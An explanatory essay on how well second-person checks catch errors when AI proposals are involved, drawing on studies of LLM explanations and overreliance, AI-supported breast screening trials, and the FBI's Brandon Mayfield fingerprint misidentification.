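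Only notes written before the drafter sees the AI output are good evidence of independent thinking, because the output could not have influenced them. If the notes give the income as 1,250 euros a month and the proposal gives it as 2,150, the office knows that at least one is wrong. If both give the same figure, two separate readings of the payslips agree.

A justification written afterwards can't show whether the drafter checked the AI's proposal, because people can usually find arguments for a conclusion they have already accepted. Suppose half the drafters check the proposal properly and half just accept it. The careful ones write a convincing justification 95% of the time and the others 85% of the time, since they know from the proposal what to argue. An approver who reads a convincing justification should then put the chance that its drafter checked at 53% (0.95 ÷ 1.80), only slightly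 above the 50% before reading it. If a language model writes all the justifications, they are equally convincing whether or not the drafter looked at the file, and the chance stays at 50%.

Independent notes can still be wrong, because people sometimes make the same mistake as the AI on their own, as they did in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues. The office would also need software that hides the proposal until the drafter has saved the notes.

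### Explanations written by language models

In most recent experiments, one person sees an AI's answer and a text the AI wrote to support it. Such text tends to make people follow the AI more, even when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil had passed a course. All saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

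People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive texts, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not increase reliance further and slowed people down. A refusal written in the flat tone of an official letter may therefore be harder to resist than one written in overly persuasive language.

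A more favourable result has a similar cause. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Overall this was an improvement, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In the benefits office, with 950 correct proposals and 50 wrong ones, the same changes would lead officials to accept about 45 more correct proposals and one more wrong one. That would save a good deal of needless dispute, but it would not help officials find the 50 errors that a four-eyes check is supposed to catch.

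Written rationales had a similar effect on both experts and non-experts who screened innovations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposed innovations. Evaluators with AI recommendations did better than those without. Adding written rationales made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions, and there were signs that it led them to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

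An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one when the criteria were subjective. There was no significant difference when the criteria were objective. This is mildly encouraging for payslips, which have a right answer, but less so for the concrete suppliers, where investigators have to judge whether flat prices look suspicious.

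The best evidence in favour of reading reasons comes from tests of verbal logic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. The table shows how people did with different kinds of support.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Right overall |
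|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each possible answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the explanations did help people tell good answers from bad ones, but people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. The experts' explanations helped less than the language model's, so an approver may gain less from a colleague's reasons than these results first suggest.

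Cohen and colleagues found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. People who read a language model's explanation answered correctly in only 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant. In a separate test, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident.

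The contrast most likely arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage and find errors. Visual patterns are harder to describe in words, and the descriptions are harder to check. A statement of reasons is more like an LSAT explanation because it is verbal and often logical, but it doesn't contain all the facts needed to check it.

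### When reasons replace a look at the evidence

A good explanation can also make the evidence seem unnecessary. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two evidence documents with a click in the same window. Of those who received no explanation, 83% opened every document for every claim, compared with 55% or 57% of those who received an explanation, depending on its type.

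The missing clicks did no measurable harm. People used a wrong verdict 36% of the time without an explanation and 32% or 39% of the time with one, and these differences were not significant. Many participants treated the explanations as summaries and noticed when one did not fit the evidence. One participant wrote that the explanations helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic". People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

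Benefits officials would probably open fewer documents than these participants did. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people clicked links to evidence on other websites only 10% to 28% of the time. An approver may have to open another program and scroll through a scanned file. These participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and only eight claims to judge.

Reasons against the AI's answer may reduce overreliance more than reasons for it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing people such counter-explanations when their trust in the AI was high cut overreliance by 10% to 23%. The benefit shrank when the counter-explanations appeared every time, and in one setting people with high trust then did worse than with none. This supports Fink's suggestion that officials should discuss alternative outcomes, but also suggests that a compulsory paragraph headed "alternatives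 considered" would soon have little effect.

### A good letter about a misread payslip

The benefit claim shows how much an approver can tell from the reasons alone. Suppose the income limit is 1,500 euros a month. The claimant earns 1,250 euros, but her March payslip also includes 900 euros of back pay. The AI system adds the two, and the drafter accepts the total. The refusal letter, which is clear and polite, states that her monthly income is 2,150 euros, 650 euros above the current limit of 1,500 euros.

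| Question for the approver | From the letter | From the file |
|---|---|---|
| Does the letter cite the right rule? | Yes | Nothing to add, unless her circumstances call for a different rule |
| Does the refusal follow from the figures? | Yes, 2,150 is more than 1,500 | Nothing to add |
| Is 2,150 euros her usual monthly income? | The letter asserts it | No, the payslip labels 900 euros as back pay |
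| Did the office look at more than one month? | The letter doesn't mention it | The February payslip shows 1,250 euros |

An approver who reads only the letter will approve it, however attentive or well trained in law.

The letter alone would be enough to catch other mistakes. The drafter might have applied the limit for a single person to a mother of two, compared a yearly income with a monthly limit, or claimed, without naming any evidence, that she had failed to report a change. An approver who knows the rules can spot such errors in a minute or two without opening the file, and can tell the drafter exactly what to fix. If the office approved only results, the approver would see just the word "refuse" and would have to redo the whole case to find any of these errors. This is a strong argument for reviewing reasons, and the LSAT results support it.

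Written reasons also leave a record, which matters most when both officials have missed the error. The claimant knows what she earns, so when she reads that her monthly income is 2,150 euros, she can see the mistake at once and appeal with her February payslip. If the letter said only that she did not meet the conditions, she would have to guess why. Even with the reasons, she goes without the money until the appeal succeeds, and some claimants never appeal.

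How much the office gains from opening the file depends on where its errors are. Take the 30 wrong drafts that reach the approver in the earlier example, and assume that 12 have a flaw in the letter and 18 have errors that can be found only by checking the file. The approver notices 80% of the first kind, and 70% of the second kind when looking at the payslips but none otherwise. If approvers open the payslips for 83% of drafts, about 10 wrong decisions remain. If well-written letters reduce that share to 56%, about 13 remain. If approvers never opened the file, about 20 would remain. The 83% and 56% are the shares Warren and colleagues found with and without explanations, and are only a rough guide here.

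By asking for more specific reasons, the office can make some errors visible in the letter that would otherwise be visible only in the file. If the drafter had to list each payment with its date, description and source document, the letter would show "back pay, 900 euros" above a claim about monthly income. The approver could then catch the mistake by reading the letter, as the LSAT participants could. The drafter would have to make the list from the payslips, because the AI system might repeat its misreading in the list as "wages, 2,150 euros".

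### Having to answer for the decision

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran another flight-simulator experiment, in which they made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to a summary in *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), these participants verified the automated aid's advice more and made fewer errors due to automation bias.

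In an earlier experiment by the same research group, however, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*). The group's *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. An agency can require staff to answer for their decisions more easily than it can make them feel accountable.

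Kupfer and colleagues tested something much closer to a statement of reasons. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers and choose five of ten applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard, supposedly based on AI, rated the applicants. For each post, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by clicking through to an applicant's details.

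A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that such systems make errors and was told to check all the relevant information. The third group read that the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Control | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
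|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People who received the warning opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first post and read more of the applicants' interviews for the second. Telling people that they were responsible and would have to explain themselves had no significant effect on how much they checked. Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, so asking staff whether a training course worked may not show whether it improved their decisions.

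The experiment is older, and its conditions slightly favored the control group. The task was easy, with more than four in five choices correct in every group, so there was little room to improve. Students in a laboratory also expect somebody to evaluate them, whatever their instructions say. Even so, a paragraph about legal responsibility had less effect than a paragraph about errors, and the instructions officials receive often include a paragraph about legal responsibility.

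Kupfer and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that people decide better when they must answer for how they decided than when they must answer for the result. An official who answers only for results can reasonably hope that the system is right, while one who has to show which payslips went into the calculation must look at them. However, forecasters who answer for results over many months can become more accurate than those who answer for their method. Forecasters find out whether they were right, but a benefits office hears about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant complains.

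Other experiments suggest that accountability helps under some conditions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors only when they were not held accountable. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people made better decisions with AI advice when they were under pressure to perform, whereas explanations increased overreliance. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing the question more directly by making people who forecast product demand answerable for the AI's errors. It is due to run until December 2027.

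Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that people who expect to justify themselves may decide worse because they try to anticipate what the other person wants to hear. The safe course for a drafter is to follow the AI system if the approver is known to trust it, or to read the payslips first if the approver is known to ask for them. The approver's habits may therefore influence the drafter more than the formal duty to obtain approval does.

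Accountability gets harder to maintain as AI systems improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on organisations that pay people to oversee AI. Modern systems fail rarely and unpredictably, so the more reliable a system is, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to watch for failures.

If 5% of proposals in the benefits office are wrong and one error in ten comes to light, an official who skips a check has a 0.5% chance of being caught. If a better system gets only 0.5% of proposals wrong, that chance falls to 0.05%. The consequences of being caught would then have to be ten times as serious to deter the official equally, and no office could justify that for a single missed payslip.

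Both the EDPS checklist and Kupfer and colleagues recommend planting errors, which avoids the problem because the office knows about every planted error that an official misses. If the office planted an error in 1% of drafts, an official who skipped a check would have about a 1% chance of being caught, twice as high as under the old system. The office would have to remove the planted errors before any letter went out. It would also have to vary them, because officials who only ever met planted mistakes in the arithmetic would learn to check only the arithmetic.

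## Breast screening: two readers and an AI

European breast screening programmes use a four-eyes check on a very large scale, and they measure how well it works. Two specialists, called readers, each examine a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group arbitrates, often at a consensus meeting. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

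Screening in England finds cancer in about nine of every 1,000 women. Doctors diagnose some of the missed cancers before the woman's next screening. Programmes count these interval cancers to judge how much screening misses, though not every one was a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37.

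### What the second reader adds

The second reader finds a few more cancers but often causes more false alarms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports a gain of 0.8 per 1,000 in one Dutch region, where the second reader also raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. That is about six more women per 1,000 sent for tests, about five of whom did not have cancer.

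Arbitration can remove false alarms as well. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women screened in England between 2012 and 2014, where every disagreement went to arbitration. Adding up their figures gives these totals:

| | First reader's decisions | After second reader and arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 58,863 | 45,768 |
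| Cancers found | 8,783 | 9,656 |

The full procedure found 10% more cancers than the first reader and recalled 22% fewer women. This comparison slightly overstates the procedure's benefit, because the records can't show how many women with cancer the first reader wanted to recall but the arbiters sent home. The extra cancers may also matter less than average. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier English analysis in which the cancers found only by the second reader were smaller and of lower grade, and some such cancers might never have harmed the woman.

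### Blinded and open second reading

English centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first one's decision. The second reader was blinded to it for 34% of the women in this study. When the first reader wanted a recall, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and unblinded ones in 33.0%. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, blinding made almost no difference. Second readers wanted to recall about 2.3% of these women at their first screening either way.

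So the second readers seem to have been influenced by a colleague's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision not to recall her. This may be because second readers learn very little from "no recall", which is the answer for about 95% of women, whereas a recall suggests that there is something to find. A draft refusal in the benefits office is more like a recall, because it gives a specific ground that the approver can adopt.

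When the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the case usually skips arbitration. The outcomes are consistent with this. With blinding, the programme recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16% without it) and found about as many cancers, so a larger share of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%).

Blinding may not have caused all of this. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier decision to see in either case. The centres that used blinding may have been more cautious about recalls. But recalls were also lower with blinding within the six centres that used both methods, which makes it more likely that blinding had some effect.

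A Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger benefit from blinding. Blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for open double reading, but it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. That programme had no arbitration. Independent readers disagree more often, so a programme needs a good way to settle disagreements if it is to detect the extra cancers without the extra biopsies.

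### Where the AI comes in

Screening programmes are short of radiologists, so much of the interest in AI is in reducing the number of readings they must do. AI can take several roles, and each affects the independence of the check differently.

| Role of the AI | Independence kept | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader | The remaining reader and the AI judge separately | If they agree that nothing is wrong, no second person looks |
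| Sorts images into those that get one reader and those that get two | Readers can still judge for themselves if the programme hides the score | A wrong low score removes the second reader from an image that needed one |
| Marks suspicious spots for both readers | Two people still examine the image | The same wrong or missing mark can mislead both |
| Raises an alarm after both readers have finished | Neither reader knows the AI's answer | Arbiters know that the readers saw no reason to recall |

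The last role preserves the most independence, but it saves no readings and adds some.

Programmes do not always apply these roles consistently. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could choose whether to read with AI support. Both readers used it for 107,769 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. For the remaining 59%, only one reader used it. Nobody had planned this arrangement, but it meant that the other reader could not have copied a mistake from the AI.

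### How far a wrong suggestion can pull a radiologist

The usual evidence for automation bias in this field comes from an older paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested category for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

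| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged 54.5% of the images when the suggestion was wrong. If two of them saw the same wrong suggestion and erred independently, both would misjudge the image 30% of the time (0.545 × 0.545). For two inexperienced radiologists, the figure would be 64%.

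These figures probably overstate the danger in a real programme. They compare radiologists' results after right and wrong suggestions, but not with their results when reading unaided. A radiologist can also choose the wrong BI-RADS category and still make the right recall decision. And the experimenters chose the errors, so they were not the mistakes a real system makes.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on real screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

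The design removed most of the independence that double reading can offer. The second reader could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, and every reader knew the AI score. For higher scores, readers could also display the AI's marks after looking at the image without them. Lång and colleagues did this because they wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones.

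| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the interval cancer data come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists working with the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

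The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit but does not show a reduction, although the university announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

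Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it. Most of this improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 additional cancers might have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

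Even so, a much less independent check did at least as well as two people without AI. The simplest explanation is that the AI ranked images well. Among the first 40,000 or so women screened with it, 208 of the 244 cancers found were in the 2,875 images with a score of 10, the high-risk group. If a second reader adds one cancer for every ten that the first finds, roughly as in England, second readings would find one extra cancer per 150 high-risk images and one per 10,000 other images. The programme therefore missed very few extra cancers by concentrating second readings on the high-risk images.

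The radiologists also didn't follow the AI blindly. They were instructed to recall every woman in the highest 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Overreliance would be harder to detect at the low end of the scale, where radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, or one in about 5,000. A reader who stopped looking at these images would be right nearly every time, and the programme would learn of the mistakes only through interval cancers. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on the system more once they regard it as safe. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust may have helped readers find more cancers later in the trial, so trust could help or harm depending on whether the AI is right.

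MASAI tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also had no group in which two blinded readers worked with AI, and such a group might have done even better.

### When the AI sees something that people do not

Arbiters tend to be sceptical of an alarm that only the AI has raised. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the AI read the mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for 5,480 flagged women. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

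| Who flagged the image | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In the discussion, the group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, cancer was far more common in those the AI had flagged. Part of that gap arises because the group was stricter with the AI's flags, keeping only the most convincing. The last column allows for this, and it still shows twice as many cancers found per AI flag as per flag from one radiologist.

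The rows with two flags are more relevant to a four-eyes check. When both radiologists were suspicious and the AI was not, the group recalled more than half of the women, and nearly all of them turned out to be healthy. Agreement between the AI and one radiologist was much better evidence of cancer, yet it led to fewer recalls. Two people with the same training apparently find the same harmless shapes suspicious, so a second opinion is worth more when it comes from a source that makes different mistakes.

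*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience in Scotland, where arbiters saw the AI's alarms only after the normal double reading was over. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. The arbiters recalled 55 of them (4.1%), and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration once, so the AI's alarm led arbiters to reverse a decision that colleagues had discussed.

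Arbiters spent at most 30 seconds each on 63% of these alarms. Their most common reason for dismissing an alarm was that the image had not changed noticeably since the woman's last screening. Some of the women whose alarms were dismissed may have had cancer, but neither the Scottish study nor ScreenTrustCAD had yet followed them long enough to show whether they did.

### How often arbiters overrule a correct alarm

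A British study could count these mistakes because it used old mammograms from women whose later history was known. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, kept the first reader's original decisions for 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, both for this arrangement and for the original one with two human readers. Of the women, 723 had cancer that was found at the original screening, before the next screening, or at the next screening about three years later.

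After arbitration, one reader with the AI detected 49.2% of these cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. The reader and AI also raised slightly fewer false alarms. These results met the study's aim of showing that the AI arrangement was not worse.

Before arbitration, however, the AI arrangement had looked considerably better at finding cancers early:

| Cancers flagged | AI and one reader, before arbitration | AI and one reader, after | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after |
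|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Arbitration removed most of the advantage. The arbiters overruled 93 correct AI alarms, 80 of them for cancers that doctors found only later. On its own, the AI had flagged about 105 women with such cancers (27% of the interval cancers and 29% of those found at the next screening), so the arbiters dismissed roughly three quarters of its early warnings. They dismissed nearly the same share of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124, or 74%), so they could hardly tell correct alarms from false ones for these early cancers.

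Not all 93 decisions were necessarily careless. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, and researchers could compare the boxes with the true location of the cancer in 84 of the cases. In 36 of these, no box was in the right place. The AI was right that the woman had cancer, but it gave the arbiters nothing that would have convinced a careful person. In another 20, it marked the cancer but also areas without cancer.

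The arbiters could also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, while only about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI did. Most alarms can reasonably be dismissed if the spot has not changed in three years, but this reasoning may have misled the arbiters about slow-growing cancers.

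Replacing a reader also shifted work to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recall. Assuming one arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively. Warren, Venton and colleagues think that feedback on which alarms turned out to be cancer would help readers judge when to trust the AI.

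### From mammograms to administrative decisions

Other four-eyes checks should also benefit when the two checkers make different errors, and they should also need arbitration. An agency could also copy MASAI and send only risky drafts to an approver, but its risk score would have to predict which drafts are wrong. A system that has confidently misread a payslip might well rate its own refusal as low-risk, and then no approver would check it.

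MASAI's researchers could test their sorting because missed cancers eventually become apparent. Most agencies have no equivalent way to discover their mistakes. Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but claimants who wrongly receive money rarely challenge the decision. Without follow-up, an office that halved its second checks would save money and could easily assume that quality had not fallen.

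The radiologists' scepticism may not carry over to the benefits office either. Only 11 of the 1,345 Scottish alarms led to a cancer diagnosis, so arbiters there get constant practice in rejecting what the AI flags. Benefits officials mostly practise accepting proposals, because 950 of 1,000 are correct. Their position is closer to that of a radiologist looking at an image with a score of 2.

A reader's output is also much simpler than an official's, because the reader decides only whether the woman should come back for further tests, which will establish what is wrong. If the AI raises a correct alarm but marks the wrong spot, recalling the woman may still save her life. But an approver can't approve a correct refusal that gives the wrong grounds, because the claimant needs the true grounds to decide whether to appeal. None of the screening studies measured how well a second person checks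 the reasons for a decision.

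## Police identifications confirmed by a second examiner

Police examiners who match a fingerprint or a face often never find out whether they were right, whereas screening programmes eventually learn which women had cancer. A wrong match can lead to an arrest without anyone ever finding the real culprit. The errors at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Detroit police are unusually well documented because one led to an official inquiry and the others to lawsuits. In each case, a computer searched a large database for possible matches, and people then had to decide whether it had found the culprit.

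### A fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near a station and sent images of the fingerprints on it to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI's laboratory handled one of those prints.

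Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked features of the print and had a computer compare them with databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager on a car burglary charge that a court later dismissed. Green compared the prints side by side and concluded that Mayfield's left index finger had made the print.

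The identification was wrong. The print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the database, so none of the candidates on the list was a true match. But the computer had found a fingerprint unusually similar to Daoud's, which the Inspector General warns is a particular hazard of searching very large databases.

A resemblance that would be damning in a suspect detectives had found some other way is much weaker evidence when it comes from a computer search. Suppose, for illustration, that only one finger in a billion resembles a given print closely enough to fool an examiner. If detectives compare the print with the fingers of ten suspects, the chance of finding such a finger is one in ten million. If a computer searches the roughly 470 million fingers of 47 million people, the chance is about 37%.

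### Who looked at the match

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. In fact many more people looked at this one:

| Who | Knew of the FBI's match? | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terry Green, first examiner | There was none yet | Full comparison | Match |
| John Massey, verifier | Yes | Formal verification | Match |
| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Yes | Reviewed the other two examiners' results | Agreed |
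| Two other FBI examiners | Apparently | Looked at the prints informally | Noticed differences but made no formal objection |
| Another unit chief | Yes | Checked the format of the report | Did not assess the match |
| Kenneth Moses, expert appointed by the court | Yes | Reviewed the FBI's match | Match |
| Spanish police laboratory | Apparently | Its own comparison | No match |

Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before he decided. Wieners told investigators that the upper left part of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go" because it didn't fit Mayfield's finger, but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch. He also admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, which at that stage was not a complete examination.

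Both informal reviewers saw dissimilarities, and one was worried about the same upper left area. One decided that the comparison was too difficult for the time he had, and the other may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Their doubts were enough to justify another look, but neither man had a duty to record them, and nobody else had to answer them.

When the FBI applied for a warrant in May, it stated in its affidavit that both Wieners and Massey had verified a "100% identification". At the time of the original identification, only two of the three experts had carried out a full examination, and the second knew what the first had found. A judge would naturally read the affidavit as saying that all three had reached the same result.

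### Why verification failed

After the error came to light, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts. Several members thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the verification, and blamed a culture in which "[t]o disagree was not an expected response". The Inspector General, however, found too little evidence that the procedure had caused this error. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning. Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, had made the same mistake.

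Moses was under no pressure to agree with a colleague, but he knew the FBI had already made the identification because the court had appointed him to review it. His error therefore can't show that a blinded examiner would have agreed too.

The laboratory's general record is more troubling. Every FBI examiner whom investigators interviewed said it was extremely unusual for a verifier to refuse to confirm an identification. Wieners had not had to settle any such dispute since he became unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. If verifiers had refused even one in 1,000, he should have seen a few. The first examiners may have been very careful. But according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), a supervisor could also pick another verifier when the first one declined, without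 recording it, so a refusal could go unrecorded and never reach the unit chief as a dispute.

The main errors occurred during the comparison. Green found about ten points where the ridges in the two prints corresponded unusually well. He then thought he saw others in blurred parts of the Madrid print because he had seen them in Mayfield's, which the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. The FBI counted 15 matching points. Five were at most distortions, and for seven of the other ten, the examiners could not accurately tell whether a ridge ended or split. The Inspector General thinks Green would probably have avoided this error if he had recorded what he could see in the Madrid print before comparing it closely with Mayfield's.

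An examiner who knows which finger is supposed to match can mistake a smudge for a ridge. Similarly, an approver who has seen the drafter's income figure may think the payslip shows the same figure when it doesn't.

### How the Spanish police came to disagree

On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, before asking the Spanish laboratory for its reasons, the FBI laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident" in the match.

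The Spanish had also noticed the upper left part of the print. They counted the ridges between two points there and found that the count didn't fit Mayfield's print. When Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's view, a Spanish examiner said they had found eight points of similarity but several worrying differences. Wieners had an explanation for each difference. The FBI's representative in Madrid reported that all the Spanish staff "seemed satisfied". Two Spanish officials later told investigators that the presentation had impressed them but that nobody had agreed with it. The Spanish had promised only to look again, and their director then put three teams on the task.

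The Inspector General found each of the FBI's explanations plausible on its own, but thought that together they required too much rationalisation. An approver who reviews reasons by asking about one discrepancy at a time may get a reasonable answer every time and never consider how likely it is that all the answers are true.

The investigation of Mayfield followed the same pattern. The FBI watched him around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing linking him to the bombings. His passport had expired, so investigators considered whether he had travelled under a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain. They also learned that he was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners had not known this when they made the match, but Wieners admitted that the laboratory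 might have re-examined it more sceptically if the print had led to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

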